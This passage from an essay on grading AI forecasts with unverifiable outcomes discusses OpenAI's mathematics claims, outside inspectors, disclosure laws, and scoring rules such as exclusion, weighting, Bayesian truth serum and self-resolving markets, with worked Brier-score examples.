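All three are far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, as Leech and colleagues point out. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the later problems were harder, because it hasn't published the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to release them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such a list would be very useful to a grader. Without it, if a forecaster predicted that AI would fail at a particular problem, the problem's absence from the release could mean either that the model failed or that OpenAI never gave it the problem.

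Even the number of Lean proofs is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean proofs, which is 34% of 372 rather than 42%. The two counts may use different definitions, or OpenAI may have added proofs between them. To grade a forecast that the share would exceed 40%, a grader would need a dated copy of the repository.

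Human readers have to check results that lack a Lean proof, and errors appeared quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the issues in an internal audit. If only outsiders caught the error, that would suggest that OpenAI's own checks were weak and that the remaining papers deserve less trust.

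Errors can spread because some of the papers rely on each other. The release includes a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof uses two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.9³, or about 73%. A grader who wants to count the main result has to check all three.

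Seventeen manuscripts, about 2% of the total, were corrected or withdrawn, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate because few people had read most of the papers by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. It is sensible to grade an unformalised result "open" until specialists have read it, even if most will eventually hold up.

### How much did people help?

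Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who wrote it. The result is the same whether a model worked alone, a mathematician suggested the main idea, or a team spent a month repairing the argument. This matters for any forecast about what AI will do without human help.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its October results than about the olympiad. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The zeta result was an exception to the usual procedure, and people edited its write-up for readability.

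OpenAI's claims are still self-reports. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, fewer than 3% of the families. Outsiders can't test the claims about single prompts and single agents while the model is unreleased. The computing figure of three hours per result is also self-reported. Leech and colleagues argue that it rules out the use of thousands of agents at once, which is true if the figure is accurate.

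"Help" can also mean several things. People used the model that had found the arguments to prepare the manuscripts for ten results that OpenAI published in August, according to a company statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That would count against a forecast that AI would write the papers alone, but not against one that it would find the proofs. People can also help by choosing the question. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the October questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them, and they suspect that the model posed these questions itself. If so, people did less than the phrase "problems it was given" implies, but some of the 372 may not be long-standing open problems.

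The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The Lean code can't settle the dispute because it contains the finished proof but not a record of where the ideas came from. A grader who wants to know whether AI solved the problem independently would need OpenAI's logs.

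Releasing the model would allow a better test. Outsiders could give it new problems, since the answers to the old ones are now public, and watch it work. Success would show that the model can do such work alone, which is what most forecasts are about, though it wouldn't prove that nobody helped in September or October. A later test might not settle forecasts with a deadline, because a model that passes in 2027 may have changed since 2026.

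### Reviewers chosen by the company

A company can also show a result to a few experts before deciding what to publish. In May 2026, OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify an unreleased model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that one of them, Will Sawin, then improved on the model's construction. His improvement is good evidence that at least one expert had understood the argument, and the work is public, so others can read it too.

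OpenAI used outside experts in two ways for results it announced on 26 October. One result is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine the proof, two of whom, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. They are unlikely to accept a refutation of their own idea without careful checking. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately, so nobody has to rely on their verdict alone.

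The other result is about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, but hasn't published the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is reviewing it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, a grader should leave the result open. Approval from all five would be strong evidence, but outsiders would still be unable to find an error the committee had missed. The wording of a forecast could also matter, since the Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof of a "mass gap" as well as existence.

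The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which nine mathematicians formed in September, differs from committees like these. OpenAI consulted the group about the October release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed the group, but according to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of its members about an external board and they decided to set up an independent group instead. Its members are unpaid, and Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that confidentiality requirements are the only limits they have signed on what they can say in public.

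Their independence makes their advice more credible, but they advised on how to release the results and didn't certify them. They also couldn't make OpenAI follow the advice. The group had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind each result, but OpenAI published prompts for only ten results. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) goes further and asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

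### Inspectors who need permission

Mathematical results are unusually easy to check because the proof is the evidence. A claim that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research doesn't include the evidence needed to check it, so an inspector has to look at the company's records.

METR has checked private evidence for both OpenAI and Anthropic. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, but it relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about how the company had trained the model. OpenAI had to approve that report and the later one on Sol, and Anthropic's redactions left gaps in METR's 2026 assessment. Readers can check METR's reasoning where the reports include the evidence, but otherwise they have to trust METR's judgment and the company's description of its own records.

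A company's right to block publication of an inspector's report does less damage if the public knows about the inspection beforehand. Suppose a grader starts at even odds on a company's claim. The inspector endorses a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, and the company blocks half of all unfavourable reports. A favourable report raises the probability to 90%, just as it would without the veto. If no report appears, the grader should lower the probability to 10%, because silence is nine times as likely when the claim is false. The grader could not draw this inference without knowing about the inspection.

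Redaction can be worse than a veto, because a company can make a mixed report look favourable by removing the unfavourable half, and the grader can't notice a missing report as they might after a veto. This danger would be reduced if the cuts were marked and the inspector could state whether they affect the conclusion. METR's report on Sol included such a statement.

An inspector who needs to be invited back has an incentive to be lenient. METR has still published conclusions that its hosts can't have welcomed, such as its criticism of Anthropic's staff surveys and its view that Anthropic's models may already have crossed a warning threshold. That record is some protection against leniency, but the protection would be stronger if access didn't depend on each company's goodwill.

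In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who stay for months could watch work as it happens instead of reconstructing it from selected records. But their job is to assess danger, so they may have no reason to measure what a forecast grader wants, such as the share of merged code that AI wrote in a particular month.

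That gap would be easy to fill. Before an inspection starts, forecasters could submit a few precise yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI wrote more than 90% of the lines of code merged in March. The inspector would check the database and publish only the answers, which would reveal very little to competitors. The same method could work for OpenAI's research intern, if the inspector drew a random sample of tasks that take a few days and counted how many the agents completed. Readers would still have to trust the inspector, but they would no longer have to trust the company that made the claim.

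### What the law makes companies disclose

A law can require developers to disclose evidence, so that outsiders don't have to rely on an invitation to see it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require an independent audit. Developers can redact trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security, but they must keep the full version for five years.

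SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, the category closest to *AI 2027*'s Agent-1. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, but these summaries are not public. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, so a grader may learn that an incident happened but not which company was involved.

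New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incidents, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. Another Californian proposal, AB 1405, would have auditors enrol on a state register. That might help with the objection about lenient inspectors, but it wouldn't give auditors anything new to publish.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safety laws, and neither requires a company to publish the share of its code written by AI, how much its research has sped up, or the date it began using an unreleased model. That information would settle the forecasts about *AI 2027* and Amodei's prediction, but graders probably can't rely on regulation to provide it.

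### Canada's intelligence forecasts

Government intelligence agencies have long had the problem of grading secret work. In a 2014 study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports by comparing the analysts' probabilities with what later happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were often too close to 50%.

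Outside readers could check the statistical method but couldn't read the reports. They had to trust that Mandel and Barnes had extracted the forecasts fairly, without omitting embarrassing ones, and had judged the outcomes correctly. Barnes also worked for the organisation whose forecasts they were scoring. They found that the analysts were underconfident, which is somewhat reassuring because someone who wanted to flatter the analysts might have preferred to report no fault, but the selection could still have been biased.

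The study shows that private evidence can support a large and useful set of grades. Although its forecasts were secret, many of the events they concerned, such as political developments in other countries, were visible to everyone, so someone with a security clearance could have regraded a random sample of the forecasts from newspapers. Graders of AI forecasts often lack this advantage. Anyone can read a prediction like Agent-1, but a second grader would need access to the company to find out what happened.

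## Should unverifiable outcomes be excluded, counted as misses or weighted?

Even after checking every published proof, company filing and inspector's report, a grader of AI forecasts may not know how some of them turned out. The grader then needs a rule for scoring them, and the choice of rule can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does.

### Ten forecasts, four unknown outcomes

Consider an invented record of ten forecasts, each at 80%. The grader can check six of them, and finds that five of the events happened and one did not. The other four are about work inside AI companies, and no outsider knows the answer. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the six known outcomes add up to

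5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.84

If the grader thinks an unknown event has a probability q of having happened, the expected penalty for a forecast of p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

For a forecast of 80% and a q of 50%, this is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34.

| Treatment of the four | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 0.84 / 6 | 0.14 |
| Count them as misses | (0.84 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.34 |
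| Accept them as hits | (0.84 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.10 |
| Give each a 50% chance | (0.84 + 4 × 0.34) / 10 | 0.22 |

Answering 50% to every question, which requires no knowledge, would score 0.25. The forecaster does worse than that if the four unverifiable outcomes count as misses, and better under the other three rules.

When the grader gives all four the same q, the score is 0.34 − 0.24q. This equals 0.14 when q is 5/6, which is the share of the six known events that happened. Excluding the four therefore has the same effect on the average as assuming that they happened at the same rate as the other six. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is still about hidden events. The true score on all ten can't be 0.14, because it must be 0.34, 0.28, 0.22, 0.16 or 0.10, depending on how many of the four events happened.

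### Leaving them out

The main advantage of exclusion is that anyone can reproduce the grade. A reader who looks up the six public outcomes will get 0.14, regardless of their opinion of AI companies or their contacts there.

Exclusion also stops forecasters from raising their scores with claims that nobody can test. If forecasters could get credit by reporting that a friend at a company had confirmed a prediction, those with such friends would have an advantage, and some might exaggerate what they were told. Forecasters would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose progress they are supposed to judge.

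Excluding unverifiable outcomes can also preserve the incentive to be honest. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still works if the grader might check only some of the answers. If each forecast has a 60% chance of being checked, every expected penalty is 60% of what it would otherwise be, so the answer with the lowest expected penalty stays the same. But the chance of a check has to be the same whether or not the event happened, and companies may not disclose successes and failures equally often.

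The most serious objection to excluding unverifiable predictions is that they may be the important ones. If a grader of *AI 2027* keeps the predictions about benchmark scores and revenue but drops the speed-up of AI research, the grade leaves out the part of the scenario that leads to superhuman AI. The Manifold market that excluded questions about a secret Agent-1 had this problem.

Forecasters can also avoid being graded by making predictions that nobody can check. Suppose the forecaster in the example adds forty predictions about secret models, each at 99%. The score stays at 0.14 even if all forty are wrong, and the forecaster still gets the attention that bold predictions attract.

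Publishing the number of forecasts graded makes this visible, because "0.14 on 6 of 50" looks much less impressive than "0.14". A grader could also score each unchecked forecast at 0.25, the penalty for answering 50%. The original ten would then average (0.84 + 4 × 0.25) / 10, or about 0.18, and the padded record of fifty would average about 0.24. This removes most of the benefit of padding for a good forecaster, but it doesn't work on a bad one, because an average of 0.40, say, would improve with every unverifiable prediction.

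### Counting them as misses

A grader who counts unverified predictions as misses puts the burden of proof on the forecaster, who chose the wording and could have predicted something easier to check. Under this rule, forecasters can't avoid a penalty by making predictions that no one can verify. Each of the forty predictions at 99% would receive a penalty of 0.98.

The rule is fairly accurate for events that are hard to hide, such as a disaster that kills hundreds of people. It can also be fair for hidden events if forecasters know the rule in advance, because they can then lower their forecasts to allow for secrecy, as they can with a question that resolves No by default.

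Applying the rule afterwards is much harder to defend, because it changes what the forecaster predicted. It also favours people who expect little to happen. Suppose a sceptic gave 20% to each of the ten events in the example. On the six known outcomes, the sceptic scores

(5 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.04) / 6 = 0.54

That is far worse than the first forecaster's 0.14. But if the four unknown events count as misses, the record has five hits and five misses, and both forecasters score 0.34. Scoring the unknown events this way removes a large difference between the forecasters on the six events the grader could check.

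Graders can follow this rule without choosing it. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, 70.6% of the 1,499 questions resolved as No, and the Gemini agents would have annulled none on their own. All five annulments came from the Claude agent that settled disagreements. Most of the No answers were probably correct, but a system that always gives a verdict can record a No because evidence is missing, as it did with the Venezuela sanctions.

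### Accepting credible claims

Graders who accept credible claims can use testimony from the people who know most. An engineer who measured the share of code written by AI is a better source than a newspaper that never asked about it. A grader who refused all such testimony in October 2025 would have lacked Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic's merged code, which was reasonably consistent with the company's later figures.

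People at a company may want to tell a grader about a success, but few will get in touch to say that nothing happened. A grader who accepts only the claims that seem credible, and never hears about the failures, will therefore record mostly hits.

The rule is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover events that nobody has made a claim about. Suppose a credible insider confirms two of the four unknown events and nobody mentions the other two. If the grader accepts the two claims and excludes the other two events, the score is (0.84 + 2 × 0.04) / 8, or about 0.12. If the grader counts those two events as misses, the score is 0.22.

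A grader who accepts an insider's claim also treats it as certain. If the grader thinks the insider has a 90% chance of being right, the expected penalty for a forecast of 80% is 0.10, but accepting the claim reduces the penalty to 0.04.

### Weighting by the grader's probability

Weighting avoids this false certainty. A grader who thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true can give it a weight of 90%, and one who has heard nothing can use a lower figure. If these probabilities are accurate, the weighted score will on average equal the score the grader would have calculated with full knowledge.

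The drawback appears when the expected penalty is rearranged:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

As with the ordinary Brier score, the forecaster can affect only the squared gap. But here the gap is zero when p matches the grader's probability, so the forecaster scores best by reporting what the grader believes. Suppose a forecaster works at an AI company and knows that it has a secret model, while the grader gives this only a 20% chance. An honest answer of 100% receives a penalty of 0.80, while an answer of 20%, which the forecaster knows is far too low, receives only 0.16.

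A chance that the truth will come out reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the chance of a check is v whatever the outcome, and the forecaster believes b, the best answer is

v × b + (1 − v) × q

Consider a forecaster who believes an outcome is 80% likely and expects a 60% chance that it will be checked. If the grader will otherwise use its own estimate of 50%, the forecaster gains by reporting 68%, which is 40% of the way from its own belief to the grader's estimate.

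Using the forecaster's own probability, p, as q would be worse, because forecasters would in effect grade themselves. The expected penalty would be p(1 − p), so anyone who answered 0% or 100% would get a perfect score. The grader's probability has to come from another source, and forecasters shouldn't be able to predict it when they make their forecasts.

### Keeping two scores

A grader can also publish one score for the checked forecasts and another for the rest. In the example, the first score is 0.14 on six forecasts and the second is 0.34 on four, with a note that the grader gave each of those four events a 50% chance. Readers can ignore the second score if they distrust the grader, or recalculate it with a probability they prefer, such as 70%.

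The grader can also report the range of possible scores for all ten forecasts, which runs from 0.10 if all four events happened to 0.34 if none did. The grader can calculate this range without guessing what companies are hiding. It is also a good test of whether a comparison between forecasters is meaningful. If another forecaster made the same ten predictions at 60%, the score would range from 0.18 to 0.26, entirely inside the first forecaster's range. The 80% forecaster scores better if at least three of the four events happened, the 60% forecaster scores better if at most one did, and they tie at 0.22 if exactly two did.

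The weakness of reporting two scores is that people want a single number. Forecasters will tend to quote their better score, and a newspaper may leave out the explanation. A funder also can't use the scores to choose between two forecasters if each does better on one of them. But the disagreement between the scores is real in that case, and a single number would only hide it.

### When companies announce their successes

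The honesty argument for exclusion and the assumption that hidden events resemble known ones both depend on why outcomes are hidden. When files are lost, successes and failures might be missing equally often, but a company's press office probably withholds one more often than the other.

Suppose AI companies work towards 100 milestones, meet half of them, and announce 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures.

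| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milestones met | 45 | 5 |
| 50 milestones missed | 15 | 35 |

If a grader excludes the 40 unannounced cases, 60 remain, of which 45, or 75%, are successes. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 50% chance now looks underconfident, even though exactly half of the 100 milestones were met. The error arises because successes were announced more often than failures.

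Exclusion also rewards the wrong forecaster here. Someone who gave every milestone a 75% chance would score about 0.31 on all 100, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. On the 60 announced cases, the same person scores

0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.19

The overconfident forecaster now has the better record. Anyone who knows how companies behave can therefore improve their score by forecasting too high.

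Metaculus has to prevent a similar distortion in questions that can end early. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve as Yes whenever a landing happens, but as No only in 2030. If the early days counted for more after a landing, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. Metaculus avoids this by keeping the days after an early resolution in the average with a score of zero, so each day's weight doesn't depend on the outcome. It can do so because the question always gets an answer by 2030. A grader can't fix the weights this way if companies never reveal some of the answers.

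In this example, counting the unannounced cases as misses would distort the result less than excluding them. The grader would record 45 successes out of 100, close to the true 50. But suppose the companies announce only 40% of their successes, perhaps to keep them from competitors, and still announce 30% of their failures. The grader then sees 20 successes and 15 failures. Excluding the unannounced cases gives a success rate of 57%, while counting them as misses gives 20%. So the better rule depends on how many successes stay secret, which the grader doesn't know.

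Random checks would solve the problem. If an inspector with access to the companies picked 20 of the 100 milestones at random and reported every result, the companies' preferences would no longer affect which cases entered the record. The grader could exclude the other 80 without bias, though a sample of 20 could still be unrepresentative by chance. Lehmann's point about partial checking applies in this situation. In his example, people forecast whether ten scientific studies would replicate, and they have a reason to answer honestly as long as there is a chance that somebody will repeat at least one.

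### What silence shows

The same table shows how much a grader can learn from silence. Companies said nothing about 40 milestones, and they had met 5 of those, or 12.5%. More generally, if r is the probability before considering the silence, Bayes' rule gives

P(met, given silence) = r × s₁ / (r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀)

where s₁ is the chance of silence after a success and s₀ the chance of silence after a failure. With r at 50%, s₁ at 10% and s₀ at 70%, this is 0.05 / 0.40, again 12.5%. If companies stay silent after 60% of their successes, it is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Silence is strong evidence of failure in the first case and almost no evidence in the second.

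The result also depends on the starting probability. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as Yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so a grader with no better information might start there instead of at 50%. Silence would then lower the probability to about 6% in the first case and 27% in the second. This base rate covers questions on every subject, so it is a crude guide to AI milestones, but other people can look it up.

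These probabilities can go into the weighted score. If each of the four unknown events in the original example has a 12.5% chance of having happened, given the silence, the score is 0.31. If each has a 46% chance, the score is 0.23.

Weighting can also repair the bias from selective announcements. The forecaster who gave all 100 milestones a 75% chance has an average penalty of 0.19 on the 60 announced milestones. If the grader gives each of the 40 unannounced milestones its correct 12.5% chance of having happened, the average penalty on those is 0.50. The average across all 100 is then about 0.31, the same as with full knowledge. If the grader wrongly uses 46%, the overall average is just under 0.25, and the overconfident forecaster again looks slightly better than the honest one.

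A grader could estimate the rates from old cases in which the truth came out later, for instance through audited accounts, by counting how often the company had said something at the time. There won't be many such cases, and a company may change its habits.

### When silence should count against a company

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published early economic models of when an audience should treat silence as bad news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He may hide any of them but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

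An invented example shows why companies would publish their figures rather than stay silent. Suppose AI writes 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the code at five companies. If none of them publishes, outsiders guess the average, 60%, for each, so the companies at 80% and 100% gain by publishing. Outsiders then guess 40% for the remaining three, so the company at 60% publishes too. The guess for the last two falls to 30%, and the company at 40% publishes. The company at 20% has nothing to gain by publishing, but outsiders can work out its figure because it is the only one still silent.

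Counting silence as a miss would be the right rule if AI companies met Milgrom's conditions, but they often don't. Publishing can hurt a company by helping its competitors. Outsiders may not know whether a company has measured the outcome. Vague remarks about a "large majority" are hard to prove false, which weakens the ban on lying.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use, such as a forecast of annual earnings that would move the share price but not affect the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information. Investors can't distinguish such a manager from one who is hiding bad news, so silence doesn't reveal that the news is bad.

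*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, letting buyers think the test may have been inconclusive.

How much a company's silence should affect a grader's estimate depends on how likely it is that the company measured the result. Suppose a company announces every success it knows about and never announces a failure. If there is a 95% chance that it measured the result, silence lowers the probability of success from 50% to about 5%. If the chance is only 60%, silence lowers it to about 29%. A grader should therefore find out whether the company tracks a number before treating silence about it as evidence. Anthropic demonstrably tracks its share of merged code, so if it stopped publishing that figure, that would be stronger evidence than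 its silence about a quantity it may never have measured.

Companies sometimes want to hide the outcome that would make a forecast correct. A developer might readily report that its model stayed below a danger threshold but be slower to report that it crossed one. Suppose the developer stays silent after 90% of crossings and after 50% of tests without one. If the probability of a crossing was 50% beforehand, silence raises it to about 64%. Counting silence as a miss would therefore push the grade in the wrong direction for a forecast that predicted a crossing.

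Silence about a secret model like the one in *AI 2027* is harder to interpret. OpenBrain gains by keeping Agent-1 to itself for a while, and a company without such a model has no reason to announce that it lacks one. Silence is likely either way, so it should barely change the grader's estimate of whether the model exists.

### Scoring people without knowing the outcome

A weighted score compares each forecaster with one grader's opinion. Economists and computer scientists have looked for methods that instead compare people's answers with each other and reward honesty even if nobody ever learns the truth. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods.

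The simplest way to reward answers that can't be verified is to pay people whose answers match, but this can discourage them from using private knowledge. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will do better by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An employee who knows about a secret AI model would have the same reason to answer like an outsider.

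Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to reward private knowledge. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer does well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether any company had a model like Agent-1 in December 2025. Thirty say yes, but the group had predicted that only 15% would. Each yes earns log(0.30 / 0.15), or about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Each no earns log(0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the share of people giving each answer.

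The reasoning is that people treat what they know as a clue to what others know. A researcher who has seen signs of such a model will expect more colleagues to have seen them than a researcher who hasn't would. Those who have seen nothing lower the average prediction, so an answer based on real private evidence tends to be more common than the group predicted.

This works only under strong assumptions. The respondents must start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have since seen. There must be many of them, they must choose from a fixed set of answers, and each must expect the others to be honest. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ a great deal, and that respondents can earn at least as much by agreeing on a false answer. For AI, rumour is also a danger, because a false story that had reached thirty of the researchers could produce the same pattern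 as a true one.

Experiments have mostly tested a simpler approach. Many told participants that honesty would maximise their reward without explaining the scoring, which Lehmann says reliably makes answers more accurate. In one experiment, participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying them a little for each name they claimed to know led them to claim more invented names, but this effect almost disappeared when the researchers told them that truthful answers would earn the most. This is encouraging for anyone who collects testimony from people with a reason to exaggerate, but it is weak evidence for the truth serum itself, because the same instruction could work just as well without that scoring method.

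Participants who do understand how a method pays may exploit it. Peer prediction, a related method, rewards people according to how well their reports predict a partner's. In one test, players quickly settled on false reports that paid more than truthful ones. A control group that received a flat fee was more honest.

A method called reciprocal scoring has done better. In a trial that Lehmann describes, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told one group that they would earn the most by predicting expert forecasters' answers. This group was significantly more accurate than people paid a flat fee, and about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. But the experts had themselves been scored against real outcomes, and a grader can't do that for secret events. Lehmann also doubts that specialists would reveal private information if they didn't expect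 the experts' answers to reflect it.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays people according to its own final forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own probability. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else earns

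r × log(p / p₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

where p is the person's forecast, p₀ the forecast just before it and r the final one. Suppose someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market ends at 80%, the person earns about 0.17, and if it ends at 40%, the person loses about 0.17. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

The final forecast stands in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the earlier ones. To mislead the market, someone would have to influence a stranger who may arrive much later and have plenty of other evidence. Forecasters near the end could still sway the final forecast, so they get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if enough informed people follow, each person does best by being honest as long as everyone else is.

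The proof requires forecasters to be rational, indifferent to risk and alike in their starting beliefs. Each must also have some evidence of their own that is useful but not decisive, and these pieces of evidence must be independent of one another given the true answer. That last condition is the hardest to meet for events inside AI companies. If fifty forecasters have all read the same OpenAI blog post, the fiftieth knows little more than the first, and the final forecast mostly reflects how far people trust OpenAI. Employees with better evidence may be bound by confidentiality agreements.

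Participants could also all give the same forecast, whatever they know. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible, because nobody would then earn anything. They had not tested the market on real people, and they call such tests the most important next step. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for methods of this kind is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business.

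Even a perfect market would reveal only what people honestly believed, not what happened. Suppose the market's final forecast gave a 20% chance that a secret model existed, and it did exist. Someone who had said 80% would get a penalty of 0.52 if the grader used the market's figure as q, but 0.04 if the grader knew the truth. The forecasters it is most important to identify are those who see something everyone else has missed, and they would score badly under this system.

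Organisers of a prediction market have used closing prices in place of outcomes at least once. Psychologists had traded on whether studies in the large Many Labs 2 project would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices, and none of the traders objected. The market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected the replications to decide their pay, so their honest trading doesn't show how people would trade if they knew the outcome would never be known.
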